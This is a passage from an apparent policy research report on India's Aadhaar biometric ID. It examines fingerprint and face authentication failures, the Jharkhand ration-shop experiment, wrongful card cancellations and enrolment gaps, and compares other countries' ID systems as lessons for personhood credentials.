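The 0.03% figure is almost certainly too optimistic for Aadhaar. If the official 6.5% already excludes people who succeeded on a same-day retry, as the 12% does, then it counts only people who still failed after retrying, and it makes no sense to cube it. The causes also suggest that the same people will fail repeatedly, since a bricklayer's fingertips will be no better on the third try.

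The Economic Survey estimated a 5% failure rate in Krishna district, Andhra Pradesh. If those failures were random, about one person in 8,000 would fail three tries in a row. Singh and Chhatre found that one ration card in 40 failed across the state, even though a household can usually send more than one member. The two sources may define failure differently, but the gap between one in 8,000 and one in 40 is wide enough to suggest that failures cluster on particular people.

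Several per cent of fingerprint users may therefore be unable to rely on their fingerprints at all. They won't necessarily lose the service, because UIDAI's rules require every organisation that uses Aadhaar to provide a back-up, though the rules don't guarantee that it works at a ration shop. An issuer of personhood credentials that required a biometric scan at each renewal would need to know how far failures are concentrated among the same people, because extra tries would help only those whose scans had failed by chance.

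### Has face authentication helped?

UIDAI now relies mainly on face authentication to deal with worn fingerprints. Its software compares a live image from a phone camera with the photograph on the person's Aadhaar record. UIDAI launched the service in October 2021 and recorded about 170,000 face authentications by the following March and just over a billion in 2024–25. Organiser's *UIDAI records 231 Crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025) gives 282.9 million for November 2025, up from 120.4 million a year earlier. Face authentications made up about 12% of all authentications that month. Pensioners have to prove each year that they are still alive, and nearly 60% of the digital certificates they submitted that month used a face scan.

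The ministry says that face authentication especially benefits older people and manual labourers. This makes sense because work such as bricklaying wears down fingerprints but leaves the face recognisable. A phone is also cheaper than a dedicated scanner, and a pensioner can use one at home. According to the Pulitzer Center, UIDAI assessed its own product in a report written with MicroSave Consulting and put accuracy at 84% for faces, slightly above the 81% for both fingerprints and irises.

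In Rajasthan, however, face requests succeeded less often than fingerprint requests between January and April 2025 (69.1% compared with 76.3%). On one day in early May, only 390 of 747 face attempts worked. Officials cautioned that these figures include repeated attempts by the same person. Some pensioners also try their face only after their fingers have failed, so the face figures may cover people who are harder to authenticate. The data therefore do not show that face matching is less accurate for the same person, but they suggest that it has not solved the problem for pensioners.

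Ghisi Devi, a bedridden former farm worker of about 90, needed a face scan to get her pension because her fingers are too bent for a fingerprint scanner and she has no phone linked to her Aadhaar number. The app required her to blink as a liveness check, but she is hard of hearing and could not follow the instruction. It rejected her repeatedly in her dark room, then recognised her after her grandson carried her into the sunlit courtyard.

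Better lighting can fix some of these failures, but others will persist. Activists in Rajasthan told the Pulitzer Center that older people's faces no longer resemble their enrolment photographs, which may be ten years old or more. If they are right, face authentication helps middle-aged labourers more than very old ones. State officials said they had tested their pension app on only 15 to 20 people before introducing it.

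Independent evidence from 2025 and 2026 goes little further than this. Policy Circle notes that nobody has published failure rates by demographic group. Joy reported in *Parliament panel urges UIDAI to review data security breach* that in July 2025 members of parliament's audit committee told officials that people were losing benefits because their biometrics did not match. The officials pointed to face recognition as an alternative. That December, unions representing 110,000 childcare workers in Maharashtra went to court over compulsory face checks, which they called error-prone. These complaints justify a test in which the same people try both methods and the results are broken down by age, occupation and disability.

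In Rajasthan, one-time passwords succeeded more often than any other method, over 90% of the time. But the pensions department considered them too unreliable, because a family could use a dead relative's phone to keep collecting the pension. A personhood credential stored on a phone would have the same weakness unless the system also checked who was holding the phone. Using a face scan for that check would bring back the failures described here.

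## What happened when food rations depended on a biometric match?

Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, introduced fingerprint checks at its ration shops in random order. This rollout provides the best evidence on whether biometric checks prevent enough theft to justify turning people away, which failure rates cannot show.

The shops belong to the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme, which covers about 800 million people and costs roughly 1% of GDP. Households with a ration card were generally entitled to 5 kg of grain per member each month. At the time of the experiment, they paid Rs 2 or 3 a kilo, 80–90% below the market price. For the average household in the study, this discount was worth Rs 595 a month, or 14% of the rural poverty line.

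### Two ways to steal grain

Such a large discount gives the dealers who run the shops a strong reason to sell the grain on the open market instead. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) cites an estimate that 42% of the grain went missing nationally in 2011–12, some of it from warehouses and trucks before it reached a shop.

Dealers can steal by claiming grain for "ghost" households and other false beneficiaries. They can also give real customers less grain than they record, for example by weighing out 4 kg and recording 5. People in Jharkhand call these cuts *katauti*. The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi also describe "bogus transactions", in which the dealer records a sale to a real household that gets nothing.

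A fingerprint check should stop claims for ghost beneficiaries, because no one can provide a matching fingerprint, and it should make bogus transactions harder. It doesn't directly stop dealers from weighing out too little food, because they can still do so after a successful match.

### How the Jharkhand experiment worked

Before the reform, a ration card carried a photograph of the head of the household, and any listed member could collect the grain. Neighbours sometimes collected it for the household, and some dealers kept their customers' cards. Dealers recorded sales in ledgers that the state rarely audited.

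In August 2016, Jharkhand began giving ration dealers electronic machines. The dealer typed in a card number, and the machine listed the household members whose Aadhaar numbers were linked to that card ("seeded"). The customer then scanned a finger. After three failed scans, they could ask for a one-time password by text message. If no one in a household was seeded, the dealer had no name to select, and the state provided no effective manual override. About 15% of shops had no usable connection, so their machines stored fingerprints for later upload without checking them.

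The state let Muralidharan and his co-authors randomise the order of the rollout across 132 sub-districts in ten districts. Shops in 87 sub-districts got machines early, and those in the other 45 got them in April and May 2017. The researchers surveyed 3,840 households, chosen to represent 15.1 million people, at the start and three more times. They measured leakage as the difference between what official records showed the state had sent to the shops and what households said they had received.

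In the areas without machines, the state sent goods worth Rs 579 per card each month and households received Rs 463 worth, so about 20% leaked. Very little of this involved ghost households. The survey team confirmed that 1.5% of the sampled households did not exist and could not settle the status of another 1.5%, so at most 3% were ghosts.

A much larger group, 15% of households, received nothing in a given month. Almost none of the real households in this group said they did not need the grain. Households that did receive grain got about 94% of their entitlement. Roughly three-quarters of the leakage came from cards on which nobody received anything, and most of those cards belonged to real families. Most of the rest came from households being given less than they were owed. Even a perfect check for ghosts could have recovered only a small part of the missing grain.

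### Fingerprint checks on their own

By early 2017, 91% of households in areas that introduced authentication early said their ration shop was authenticating customers, compared with 6% in the other areas. Muralidharan and colleagues found no measurable fall in leakage. They estimated a small increase, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded a fall of more than 1.7% of the value of the goods sent. The average household received about as much as before.

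The biometric checks raised the average household's monthly cost of collecting rations, including fares and lost working time, from Rs 41 to Rs 48, or by 17%. Wasted trips doubled, from about one every eight months to one every four. The machines also cost the state about Rs 6 a month per ration card.

The chance of receiving nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points, which implies that nearly 300,000 people lost their rations across the districts the study represents. This estimate is somewhat uncertain. If the checks had made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in ten (p < 0.1), but researchers usually require less than one in twenty.

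The estimate is more believable because of the results for the 23% of households that started with no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card. Their chance of receiving nothing rose by 10 percentage points, enough to account for the whole average increase, and the value they received fell by Rs 49 a month. These households were poorer and less educated than the rest. The effects were no worse where the mobile signal was weak, so most of the exclusion seems to have come from missing links between records, which better scanners would not have fixed.

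Leakage did not fall, because the state kept sending each shop enough grain for every card assigned to it. If a customer failed the check, the dealer still had the grain.

### What happened when the state cut deliveries

In July 2017, Jharkhand introduced "reconciliation", a policy of subtracting from each dealer's delivery the grain he should still have had in stock. Suppose a dealer hands out 85% of his quota each month. The records show the other 15% as unsold, and after eight months this adds up to 120% of a month's supply. The state then sends him nothing the following month and expects him to supply his customers from stock. If he has already sold that stock, his customers get no grain.

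The state applied this rule to everything the machines had recorded since they arrived. On average, it held dealers in the early areas responsible for 7,715 kg of grain, roughly a month's supply, and dealers in the late areas for 3,346 kg.

| Change studied | Type of evidence | Outcome | Early areas | Late areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint checks alone | Randomised | Leakage | No measurable fall | Comparison group |
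| Fingerprint checks alone | Randomised | Cost of collecting rations | Up 17% | Comparison group |
| Fingerprint checks alone | Randomised | Chance of receiving nothing | Up 2.4 points | Comparison group |
| Reconciliation, first month | Before and after | Value of grain sent | Down 37% | Down 19% |
| Reconciliation, first month | Before and after | Share of that cut borne by households | 34% | 22% |
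| Reconciliation, first month | Before and after | Chance of receiving nothing | Up 13 points | Up 4.3 points |

Leakage fell because deliveries dropped by more than household receipts did. But another 1.2 to 1.7 million people got no rations in the first month. The range depends on when districts outside the experiment received their machines. Adding the 300,000 who lost rations because of the fingerprint checks gives the study's total of 1.5 to 2 million people who lost access at some point. Dealers and customers complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months.

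Reconciliation also gave dealers a reason to turn away people whose fingerprints did not match. Drèze, Khera and Somanchi give the example of a widow with rough fingers. Before reconciliation, a dealer could give her rice without a match, because the state would send him the same amount the next month. Afterwards, the state counted any rice he gave her without a match as unsold and deducted it from his next delivery.

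### The dispute over whether leakage fell

The two groups of economists agree about the fingerprint checks. Drèze, Khera, Somanchi and Nazar Khalid surveyed 890 randomly selected households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017. They concluded that the checks caused "pain without gain", especially for widows, older people and manual workers. The experiment confirmed this with a larger sample and a control group.

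Drèze and colleagues disagree with Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar about reconciliation. In September 2020, Drèze and colleagues objected to how the three researchers had presented its results to the public. The researchers' newspaper article said that leakage had gone down but did not mention that the policy had collapsed within four months. Drèze and colleagues also said that the researchers' summaries made the fall in leakage look like a result of the randomised experiment, when reconciliation had begun everywhere at once. In their reply, the researchers accepted that they should have separated the two kinds of evidence, and explained that they had not because they were equally confident in both.

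They defended the finding on several grounds. Deliveries and leakage of rice and wheat had been steady for months, then fell abruptly in July. There was no such fall for sugar, salt or kerosene, which the state did not reconcile. The fall was larger in the areas randomly chosen to receive machines earlier. Even before reconciliation began, dealers in those areas expected the bribe for a shop licence to fall by 72%, which suggests that they expected to have less to steal. The bribe evidence is weaker because only a minority of dealers answered the question.

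Together, these points make a convincing case that reconciliation caused the fall in leakage, but they are much weaker evidence on whether it would have lasted. Drèze and colleagues call it a "temporary recovery of past leakages". The study counted grain as leaked if the state sent it and households did not receive it, even if it was still in the dealer's storeroom. When deliveries stopped and dealers handed out old stock, measured leakage fell whether or not anyone had stopped stealing. By the fourth month, according to the critics' reading of the study's estimates, leakage was above its earlier trend and households were still receiving less.

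The two sides also emphasise different figures for the early areas, where households bore 34% of the cut in the first month but 49% over the full four months. Muralidharan and colleagues consider the first month a better guide to the long run, because the state followed its own rules most closely then. But neither figure is a good forecast. Old stocks had their greatest effect in the first month, and the researchers themselves argue that this effect would not persist. The four-month figure includes a period when the state was granting exemptions under pressure.

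The authors also estimated what would have happened if the state had treated every dealer as having no old stock. They projected from the difference in stocks between early and late areas, and found that leakage would have fallen by 77% with no harm to the average household. Drèze and colleagues call the projection very speculative and doubt the statistical method behind it. The authors reply that the difference in stocks came from random assignment, which is normally a strong basis for such an estimate.

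That answers only part of the objection. The method also assumes that getting a machine early affected later results only through the size of the stocks, but dealers in the early areas had about nine more months to learn to get around the machines. A clean slate would very likely have done less damage than the policy Jharkhand chose, but the 77% figure is much less certain. The state reintroduced reconciliation in August 2018, after the surveys had ended.

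### Short measure after a successful match

During reconciliation, households reported receiving less grain than the records showed they had authenticated for. The new rules gave them a reason to accept this, because if a customer refused to confirm a full ration, the dealer's next delivery would shrink, leaving less grain to share the following month. Drèze and colleagues also describe dealers who took fingerprints without handing over grain, and others who told customers that a successful scan had failed.

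The problem persisted in 2022. Biometric Update describes checks by a food-rights group, the Khadya Suraksha Jan Adhikar Manch, in two Jharkhand villages. In one, the group found that the holders of 40 ration cards had received 57% of their grain between February and April. In the other, 100 cardholders had received about a third of theirs in February and March. In both villages the dealer had recorded the full amount. Two villages are too few to estimate a rate for the state, and the experiment had found much smaller cuts, but these cases show that a dealer can take a large share of the grain while recording full delivery.

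Checking identities cannot stop an intermediary from cheating people it has correctly identified. It can even help hide the theft, because a fingerprint makes a false record look more trustworthy. Similarly, a personhood credential could show a website that a distinct person had enrolled, but not whether that person or a broker was collecting the money an account earned.

Some states have greatly reduced theft from rations through reforms that don't require a biometric match. *Alternatives to Aadhaar-based Biometrics in the Public Distribution System* (Allu, Deo and Devalkar, 2018) reports that leakage fell in Bihar, West Bengal, Chhattisgarh and Odisha after these states replaced paper ration cards with digital ones. Drèze and colleagues say that *katauti* has virtually disappeared in Chhattisgarh. In Jharkhand, where surveys had put leakage at 80–85% in the 2000s, they credit the improvement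 before 2017 to wider coverage, computerised records, public audits and customers who knew what they were owed. These findings come from observations over time, not experiments, so they cannot show how much each reform contributed.

### Cancelling cards that had no Aadhaar link

Jharkhand also cancelled ration cards outright. On 27 March 2017, its most senior civil servant announced that every card without an Aadhaar link would become void on 5 April. That September, the state government listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements. At different times, it gave totals for the cancelled cards ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million.

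In the ten districts that Muralidharan and his co-authors studied, the state deleted about 144,000 ration cards, or 6% of the total, between October 2016 and May 2018. It deleted 36% of the cards that were not linked to Aadhaar but only 2% of those that were. The researchers also checked what had happened to the 3,901 cards in their sample. The Wire reports that 213 had been cancelled and only 26 of these were fake, so about 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households.

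A missing Aadhaar link was some evidence of fraud. About 12% of the cancelled cards were fake, compared with at most 3% of all cards. But fake cards were so rare that the state still cancelled about seven real households' cards for every fake one. An issuer of personhood credentials would have the same problem if it treated everyone who failed to renew as a bot.

The survey tested whether households existed but not whether they were entitled to rations. Drèze and colleagues accept that some may have been ineligible but think these were a small minority, because most rural households in Jharkhand qualify. They add that the state did not tell cardholders about the cancellations or explain them.

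Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl whose family was among those affected, died in September 2017. Activists and neighbours said she had been asking for rice and the family had none. The government blamed malaria, but the state food minister confirmed that it had cancelled the family's ration card because the card was not linked to Aadhaar.

National figures are less clear. The Centre for Internet and Society cites a petitioner's claim to the Supreme Court that states had cancelled about 30 million cards because they were not linked to Aadhaar. That figure is an allegation, and the Jharkhand survey is much stronger evidence of what such cancellations can do.

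### Why Andhra Pradesh had better results

The same three economists had earlier found much better results in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2014) studied biometric smartcards that the state used to pay pensions and wages from a public work scheme. The cards could check a fingerprint without an internet connection. Leakage fell, and beneficiaries found it easier to get their money.

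Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards over several years and let staff manually pay people who had no card or whose fingerprints failed. Two years after the rollout, fewer than half of payments used biometric authentication. Jharkhand's system reached more than 90% of households within six months. In Andhra Pradesh, the money recovered from fraud went to legitimate beneficiaries and government spending did not fall, whereas Jharkhand cut what it sent out. In surveys, 93% of respondents in Andhra Pradesh viewed the reform favourably, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

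Drèze and colleagues take the comparison as some support for smartcards over online Aadhaar checks. The study's researchers agree that reconciliation does not require an online check, but they attribute most of the difference to political priorities, since Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service and Jharkhand to save money. Places with poor connections saw no extra harm, which supports their view, at least on connectivity.

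The comparison cannot show which choice mattered most, because the programmes differed in other ways too. Andhra Pradesh was paying cash, and much of the fraud there involved payments claimed for people who did not exist or had done no work, which an identity check is well suited to catch. Its results are still good evidence that a check can work without being compulsory, because leakage fell even though most payments were still manual.

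### The ration rolls in 2026

A parliamentary committee reviewed the national system in July 2026. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, 99.8% of India's 205 million ration cards and 99.3% of beneficiaries are now linked to Aadhaar. The remaining 0.7% of beneficiaries would be about 5.6 million people, though most can probably still get grain through a relative on the same card.

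Near-complete seeding should make the main cause of exclusion in Jharkhand much rarer. But the seeding rate also rises when a state deletes unseeded cards. Jharkhand's rate had passed 99% by May 2018, after the state had removed over a third of the unseeded cards in the study districts. A high seeding rate is therefore weak evidence that everyone managed to link their card.

The committee counted 68 million cards removed between 2013 and 2025 and said the removals had improved targeting. They did so only to the extent that the cards were fake or their holders ineligible. Jharkhand's 88% cannot simply be applied to the whole country, since other states may have had many more ghosts, but it is a good reason not to assume that every deletion prevented fraud.

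The committee also reported 29.1 million "suspect" beneficiaries still on the rolls:

| Reason for suspicion | Number |
|---|---|
| Inactive ration card | 22 million |
| Deceased | 3.4 million |
| Duplicate | 3 million |
| Over 100 years old | 560,000 |

Some of these cases show that an Aadhaar link does not prevent every wrongful claim. If one relative can collect for the whole household, a family can go on drawing a dead member's share without anyone faking a fingerprint. A card may be inactive because the household never existed, because it has moved away, or because nobody in it can get a match. PRS Legislative Research notes that the committee found recurring biometric failures among older people and manual labourers, along with poor connections at some shops. If officials delete inactive cards without visiting the holders, they may remove people who could not collect rations because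 authentication failed.

ANI's *Panel Recommends Expanding Food Security Coverage, SMART-PDS* (2026) reports that the committee wanted a time-limited drive of in-person checks, with safeguards and a working complaints process so that genuine beneficiaries did not lose their rations. The committee also found that about 7.9 million places under the legal ceiling were empty and urged the government to fill them with eligible households.

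Many people on the rolls are real and correctly identified but may not be entitled to rations. Patrika (2026) reports that a central government study found 13.2% of beneficiaries of the free-grain scheme ineligible, rising to about 40% in West Bengal. For the same scheme, The Sentinel's *PMGKAY Survey Finds High Inclusion Errors in Meghalaya and Tripura* (2026) gives 39.2% in Tripura and 28.5% in Meghalaya. In September, the government flagged 262,000 of its own employees for possibly receiving subsidised grain wrongly, according to Hindustan Times' *PDS checks* (2026). A fingerprint can confirm that a civil servant is the person named on the card, but checking whether they qualify for rations requires information about their job and income.

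## Who never gets a national ID, or loses one?

Most of the Jharkhand families who lost rations after fingerprint checks began had no Aadhaar number linked to their ration card. Some people lack a usable ID because they never enrolled. Others enrolled with a wrong birth date or a phone number they no longer use, and others had a working ID until the authorities suspended it.

### People who never enrolled

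The best figures on who lacks Aadhaar come from *State of Aadhaar* by Totapally, Sonderegger and colleagues (2019). Their consultancy, Dalberg, ran a short survey of 147,868 people across 28 states and territories and a longer one of 19,209. Omidyar Network India, which invests in digital identity companies, paid for the work. About 102 million people, or 8% of residents, had no Aadhaar number, and some 75 million of them were children.

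| Group | Share without Aadhaar in 2019 |
|---|---|
| All residents | 8% |
| Adults | 3% |
| Homeless people | 30% |
| Third-gender people | 27% |
| Residents of Assam | 90% |
| Residents of Meghalaya | 61% |

"Third gender" is an official category in India that includes many transgender people. Household surveys reach few third-gender or homeless people, so the researchers sought out extra respondents from both groups.

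Few of these people had chosen to go without Aadhaar. Among those who lacked it, 84% of homeless people and 85% of third-gender people wanted a number but had been unable to get one. Two-thirds of the homeless people without Aadhaar had no other ID either. Introducers, who can vouch for people without papers, were evidently not reaching them. Ankita, a 40-year-old trans woman in Bengaluru, had papers but still failed to get a number after trying four times in four years. On one visit, staff refused to let her group into the enrolment centre and told them a voter card was enough.

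Most adults without Aadhaar had never applied. The most common reasons were that the enrolment centre was closed or there was none nearby (37%), and that they did not know where to go (21%). Only 9% said they lacked documents. A third of those who wanted a number had tried and failed to get one, after an average of 2.3 trips.

About three-quarters of the adults without Aadhaar lived in Assam and Meghalaya, where disputes over who was a legal resident had held up enrolment. Assam was drawing up a register of citizens, and the August 2019 version left out more than 1.9 million people. Eastern Mirror (2022) reports that these people still had no Aadhaar in March 2022, because the authorities had locked their biometrics on the Supreme Court's directions. The dispute over their citizenship kept them from getting an Aadhaar number, even though the number is not proof of citizenship.

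The 2019 figure for Assam is now badly out of date. UIDAI (2026) put coverage there at 92.6% in February 2026. Coverage was lower in Bihar (89.4%, a gap of about 14 million people) and Arunachal Pradesh (78.3%). These figures cover whole states, so we cannot tell from them whether homeless or third-gender people have caught up.

### People enrolled with wrong details

In the 2019 survey, 4% of Aadhaar holders over 15 reported a mistake on their card, most often in the date of birth. The rate was 9% among third-gender people. These figures are probably too low, because many people discover a mistake only when somebody refuses them a service. Palanethra, a factory worker in Karnataka, learned that her card had the wrong birth date when she started a job, and lost two months of retirement savings (provident fund) before she corrected it.

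Phone number records were much worse. Only 39% of adult holders had a correct number linked to their Aadhaar. Another 39% had never given one, and 15% of holders over 15 had a wrong number on file. Most adults therefore couldn't use one-time passwords, the usual alternative when a fingerprint fails. *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) also notes that few ration customers had a reliable phone number correctly linked to their Aadhaar.

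Of the people who knew of an error, 40% had tried to correct it, and one in five of those had failed. Even if enrolment were flawless, many records would still need correcting, because 12% of holders had moved, married, changed their phone number or had some other detail change since enrolling.

The survey also found that 0.8% of people had lost a major welfare benefit because of an Aadhaar problem and 3.3% had lost one for other reasons, so Aadhaar problems caused roughly one in five of these losses. But Aadhaar was the first ID of any kind for 8% of people, and 49% said they had used it to get a service they had never had before. Both sets of figures depend on respondents knowing the cause, which pensioners in particular often did not.

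### Children who miss an update

Children have two years after their fifth and fifteenth birthdays to give UIDAI their biometrics. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, UIDAI deactivates the number of a child who misses either deadline, and can remove it altogether a year later. About 4.1 million children's numbers had lapsed this way by November 2019.

The backlog is now far larger. ThePrint's *As UIDAI's budget falls to a fourth of funds sought* (2026) reports that UIDAI told a parliamentary committee it had about 170 million biometric updates pending, which it planned to clear over five years. That is one update for every eight living holders. UIDAI has not necessarily deactivated these numbers, and some of the children may still be within the two-year limit. But if UIDAI applied its rule strictly, it would cut off many times more children than it had by 2019.

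Clearing the backlog would take 34 million updates a year, on top of those for children who reach five or fifteen in the meantime. In 2018–19 UIDAI managed 8.1 million compulsory updates. It has since waived the fee for children aged 7 to 15 for a year from October 2025 and sent teams into schools. By February 2026 the teams had updated the records of 10 million pupils in 83,000 schools, according to *Aadhaar Big Update* (2026). Going to the children seems to work much better than texting their parents, but it depends on a place that nearly all of them attend.

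The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that no child could be denied a benefit for lacking an Aadhaar number. Schools did not always follow the spirit of the ruling. According to families in the 2019 survey, 0.5% of children aged 6 to 14 had been unable to enrol in school for Aadhaar-related reasons.

Personhood credentials that expire would create a similar queue, and it would include adults. Renewal could be easier if it took only a few taps on a phone, but any issuer that required people to renew in person would need places for them to do so.

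### Living people recorded as dead

UIDAI had deactivated more than 25 million Aadhaar numbers belonging to dead people by February 2026, according to PIB's government press release *Over 2.5 Crore Aadhaar Numbers of Deceased Persons Deactivated* (2026). It identifies deaths using ration and pension databases as well as death certificates, according to PIB's *UIDAI deactivates over 2 Crore Aadhaar numbers of deceased individuals* (2025), but some Indian welfare databases have recorded many living people as dead.

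The best-known cases are in Haryana, which decides who qualifies for welfare using a "family ID" database that combines records from several departments. The Pulitzer Center describes a pensioner named Chand whose payments stopped because the database listed him as dead. Six months later he protested with a placard that read, in the local dialect, "your uncle is alive". The Reporters' Collective found that Haryana had declared more than 300,000 people dead in three years, thousands of them wrongly. If 3,000 were wrong, the error rate would be about 1%.

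The Tribune's *Pension predicament digital system fails elderly citizens* reports that another Haryana pensioner lost his payments after his wife died. An official explained that the family database did not have his updated Aadhaar details. His Aadhaar record may therefore have been correct while the database's copy was out of date.

In Rajasthan, the state cancelled about 1.3 million of 9 million pensions in 2023–24, saying the pensioners had died or moved away. The Pulitzer Center found that many were alive and still living in the state, but nobody has established how many of the cancellations were mistakes. In November 2026, Patrika reported that a woman in Madhya Pradesh with leprosy and impaired sight had gone three years without a pension because her state ID listed her as dead. She went to a public hearing to ask officials to list her as alive again.

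The same thing happens on the electoral roll. Geo News' *Declared dead* (2026) follows Kamta Prasad, a 53-year-old Delhi tailor and one of 130 million people removed from the rolls in a nationwide revision. He gave up his daily wage of 250 rupees to go from office to office proving that he was alive. Volunteers said about 2,000 people in his block of about 9,000 voters had lost their place on the roll, but only he was recorded as dead.

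None of these people is known to have lost the Aadhaar number itself, but that does happen, and in July 2025 UIDAI issued instructions for reversing it. UIDAI's *Procedure for submitting request for reactivation of Aadhaar number* (2025) tells the holder to apply to a regional office, which should call them in within two weeks to scan their face, irises and fingerprints. The office then has 30 days to report the outcome. The process can take about six weeks even if everyone meets the deadlines, and the circular provides no substitute for the number in the meantime. It does require UIDAI to tell the death registry about the mistake, which could otherwise cause trouble again elsewhere.

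Election officials advised some people to register again as new voters. An issuer that allows one credential per person could not easily let people enrol again. If it kept their old biometrics on file, its software would correctly match them to their earlier enrolment.

### Why coverage near 100% can hide gaps

Officials usually measure coverage by dividing the number of IDs by the number of people. For Aadhaar, neither figure is a count of living people.

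Based on figures in ThePrint for December 2025, about 90 million people in India, or 6% of the population, had no Aadhaar number. UIDAI had issued 1.435 billion numbers, which equaled India's projected population, but it estimated that only 1.345 billion of the holders were alive. If some living people hold two numbers, even more people have none.

The figure for living holders is an estimate. Moneylife's *20mn Aadhaar Numbers of Dead Individuals Deactivated by UIDAI* reports that in 2023 the government admitted to parliament that it had calculated the figure from population projections, without knowing which holders had died. UIDAI has since deactivated 25 million numbers, but its estimates imply that about 90 million holders have died, so some 65 million of their numbers may still be active.

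The population figure is a projection too, because India last completed a census in 2011. UIDAI's *State/UT wise Aadhaar Saturation* (2023) put coverage at 94.83% at the end of February, and UIDAI's table a month later put it at 93.33%. Between the two tables, the projected population rose by 14 million and the estimate of living holders fell by 7 million. That added 21 million people to the estimated number without Aadhaar, though hardly any of them can have lost it that month.

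Migration is another problem with state figures. An earlier UIDAI table gives Delhi 23.1 million living holders and a projected population of 21.8 million, or 106% coverage. This does not mean that every homeless person in Delhi has a number. Migration could also make coverage in other states look lower than it is, if people who moved from Bihar to Delhi have a Delhi address on their Aadhaar but still count towards Bihar's projected population.

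Children probably make up much of the national gap. UIDAI (2021) put coverage of under-fives at 21.6% in May 2021, which left 89 million without an Aadhaar number. The 2019 survey implies that about 25 million lacked one. The two estimates are too far apart for both to be right, and the survey relied on what one member of each household said about the others.

Muralidharan and his co-authors recommend looking at coverage among the people a programme serves. For anyone planning to make an ID compulsory, that is the right figure to use, not the national ratio. A check that is harmless at an airport could shut out a large share of the people at a homeless shelter.

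### Uganda, Kenya, Pakistan and Nigeria

Uganda began requiring its national ID for services before many of the people who needed them had the card. *Chased Away and Left to Die* (2021), by New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice and two Ugandan organisations, estimated that up to a third of adults had no card. The researchers interviewed women, some of them pregnant, whom health centres had turned away, and older people who could not claim the state's grant for the elderly. Some of the older people had a card but could not get the grant because the card gave the wrong birth date. The interviews are good evidence of how people were excluded, but not of how often. Uganda began a mass enrolment and renewal drive in 2025. In the World Bank survey covered by Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011 World Bank says*, it was still among the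 countries where fewer than 70% of people had an ID.

In north-eastern Kenya, correct biometric matches kept Kenyans from getting national IDs. During droughts, many Kenyan Somalis had registered as refugees, or their parents had registered them, to get food and medical care from the camps. When they applied for a national ID as adults, their fingerprints matched the refugee database and officials refused them. Haki na Sheria, a rights group in the region, documented the problem in *Biometric Purgatory* (2021), and estimates of the number affected start at about 40,000. Officials wrongly treated a refugee record as proof that the person was not Kenyan, so more accurate scanners would have led them to refuse more people.

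Kenya's High Court considered the risk of exclusion in January 2020, when it ruled on Huduma Namba, a planned digital ID. The court said the government could go ahead only if it first put a proper legal framework in place. In February 2025 President William Ruto ended the extra vetting of ID applicants from the north-east, which removed one obstacle but did not by itself take anyone's fingerprints out of the refugee database.

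Pakistan's registration authority, NADRA, has blocked the cards of people it suspects of being foreigners, many of them Pashtuns whom it takes for Afghans. Since banks and phone companies require the card, a person can lose bank and phone service before anyone has determined whether they are a citizen. In 2019 NADRA declared that Hafiz Hamdullah, a former senator, was not a citizen and cancelled his card. The Islamabad High Court ruled in his favour in 2021, holding that NADRA had no power to strip people of citizenship in this way. A labourer would find it much harder than a former senator to bring such a case.

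Nigeria used phones to push people into enrolling. In December 2020 the government ordered everyone to link their SIM cards to a national identity number, and in April 2022 it stopped outgoing calls on about 73 million lines that were still unlinked. Many Nigerians have more than one line, so the number of people affected was smaller. By August 2024 the telecoms regulator reported that 153 million lines, or 96%, were linked, up from 70% that January. As with Jharkhand's ration cards, disconnecting unlinked lines also raises the percentage.

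### The 800 million people without official ID

The World Bank's *Global progress in identification* estimates that more than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity. The figure was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births nobody registered. Most of the 800 million live in Sub-Saharan Africa and in low-income countries, according to Eichholtzer's *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (2026).

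Nearly all adults in most regions now have an ID. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about 80% do, up from 72% in 2017. Men are significantly more likely than women to have an ID in 12 developing economies, and in Niger the gap reaches 20 percentage points. Poorer, rural and less educated people are also less likely to have one.

The World Bank's *Global Dataset* reports that, in the previous round of the bank's research, 46% of adults without an ID in low-income countries cited the documents required as a reason, 44% the distance and 40% the cost. Indians without Aadhaar cited distant or closed centres far more often than missing documents, perhaps because Aadhaar accepts so many kinds of documents.

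The World Bank's total combines survey data for adults with UNICEF's birth registration rates for children, so the Bank counts a child with a registered birth as covered even if the child has no ID number or card. The total also leaves out people whose ID is wrong or blocked, such as a Ugandan whose ID shows the wrong birth date.

Far more people have an ID but cannot use it online. The World Bank estimates that 2.9 billion people had no access to a digital ID for online transactions in 2024. Even where such IDs exist, only about 32% of adults in the surveyed countries said they had one. Phones don't easily solve this problem, because about 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card.

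## How do fraudsters get into Aadhaar?

People have enrolled in Aadhaar with forged papers under the same rules that keep out homeless people who have none. Fraudsters can attack Aadhaar at four points: the documents an applicant shows, the operator who enrols them, later changes to the record, and the everyday check at a bank or shop. Only some of these frauds break the limit of one number per person.

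| Fraud | What happens | Effect on one per person | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged card | Someone alters a card, and UIDAI's database stays the same | None | Anyone who accepts the card without checking it |
| False details | A real person enrols once with a wrong age, address or nationality | None | Services that rely on those details |
| False identity | UIDAI issues a number for an invented person, or a second number for a real one | Breaks it | Everyone who relies on the limit |
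| Takeover | A fraudster gains control of a real person's number | None | The rightful holder |

Forging a card is the crudest method. *Morphed Aadhaar Cards Complicate Egg Donation Racket Probe* (Rathnam, 2026) reports that police in Telangana traced 120 fabricated IDs while investigating an alleged egg-donation racket. A forged card works only where nobody checks it against UIDAI's records.

### Forged documents at enrolment

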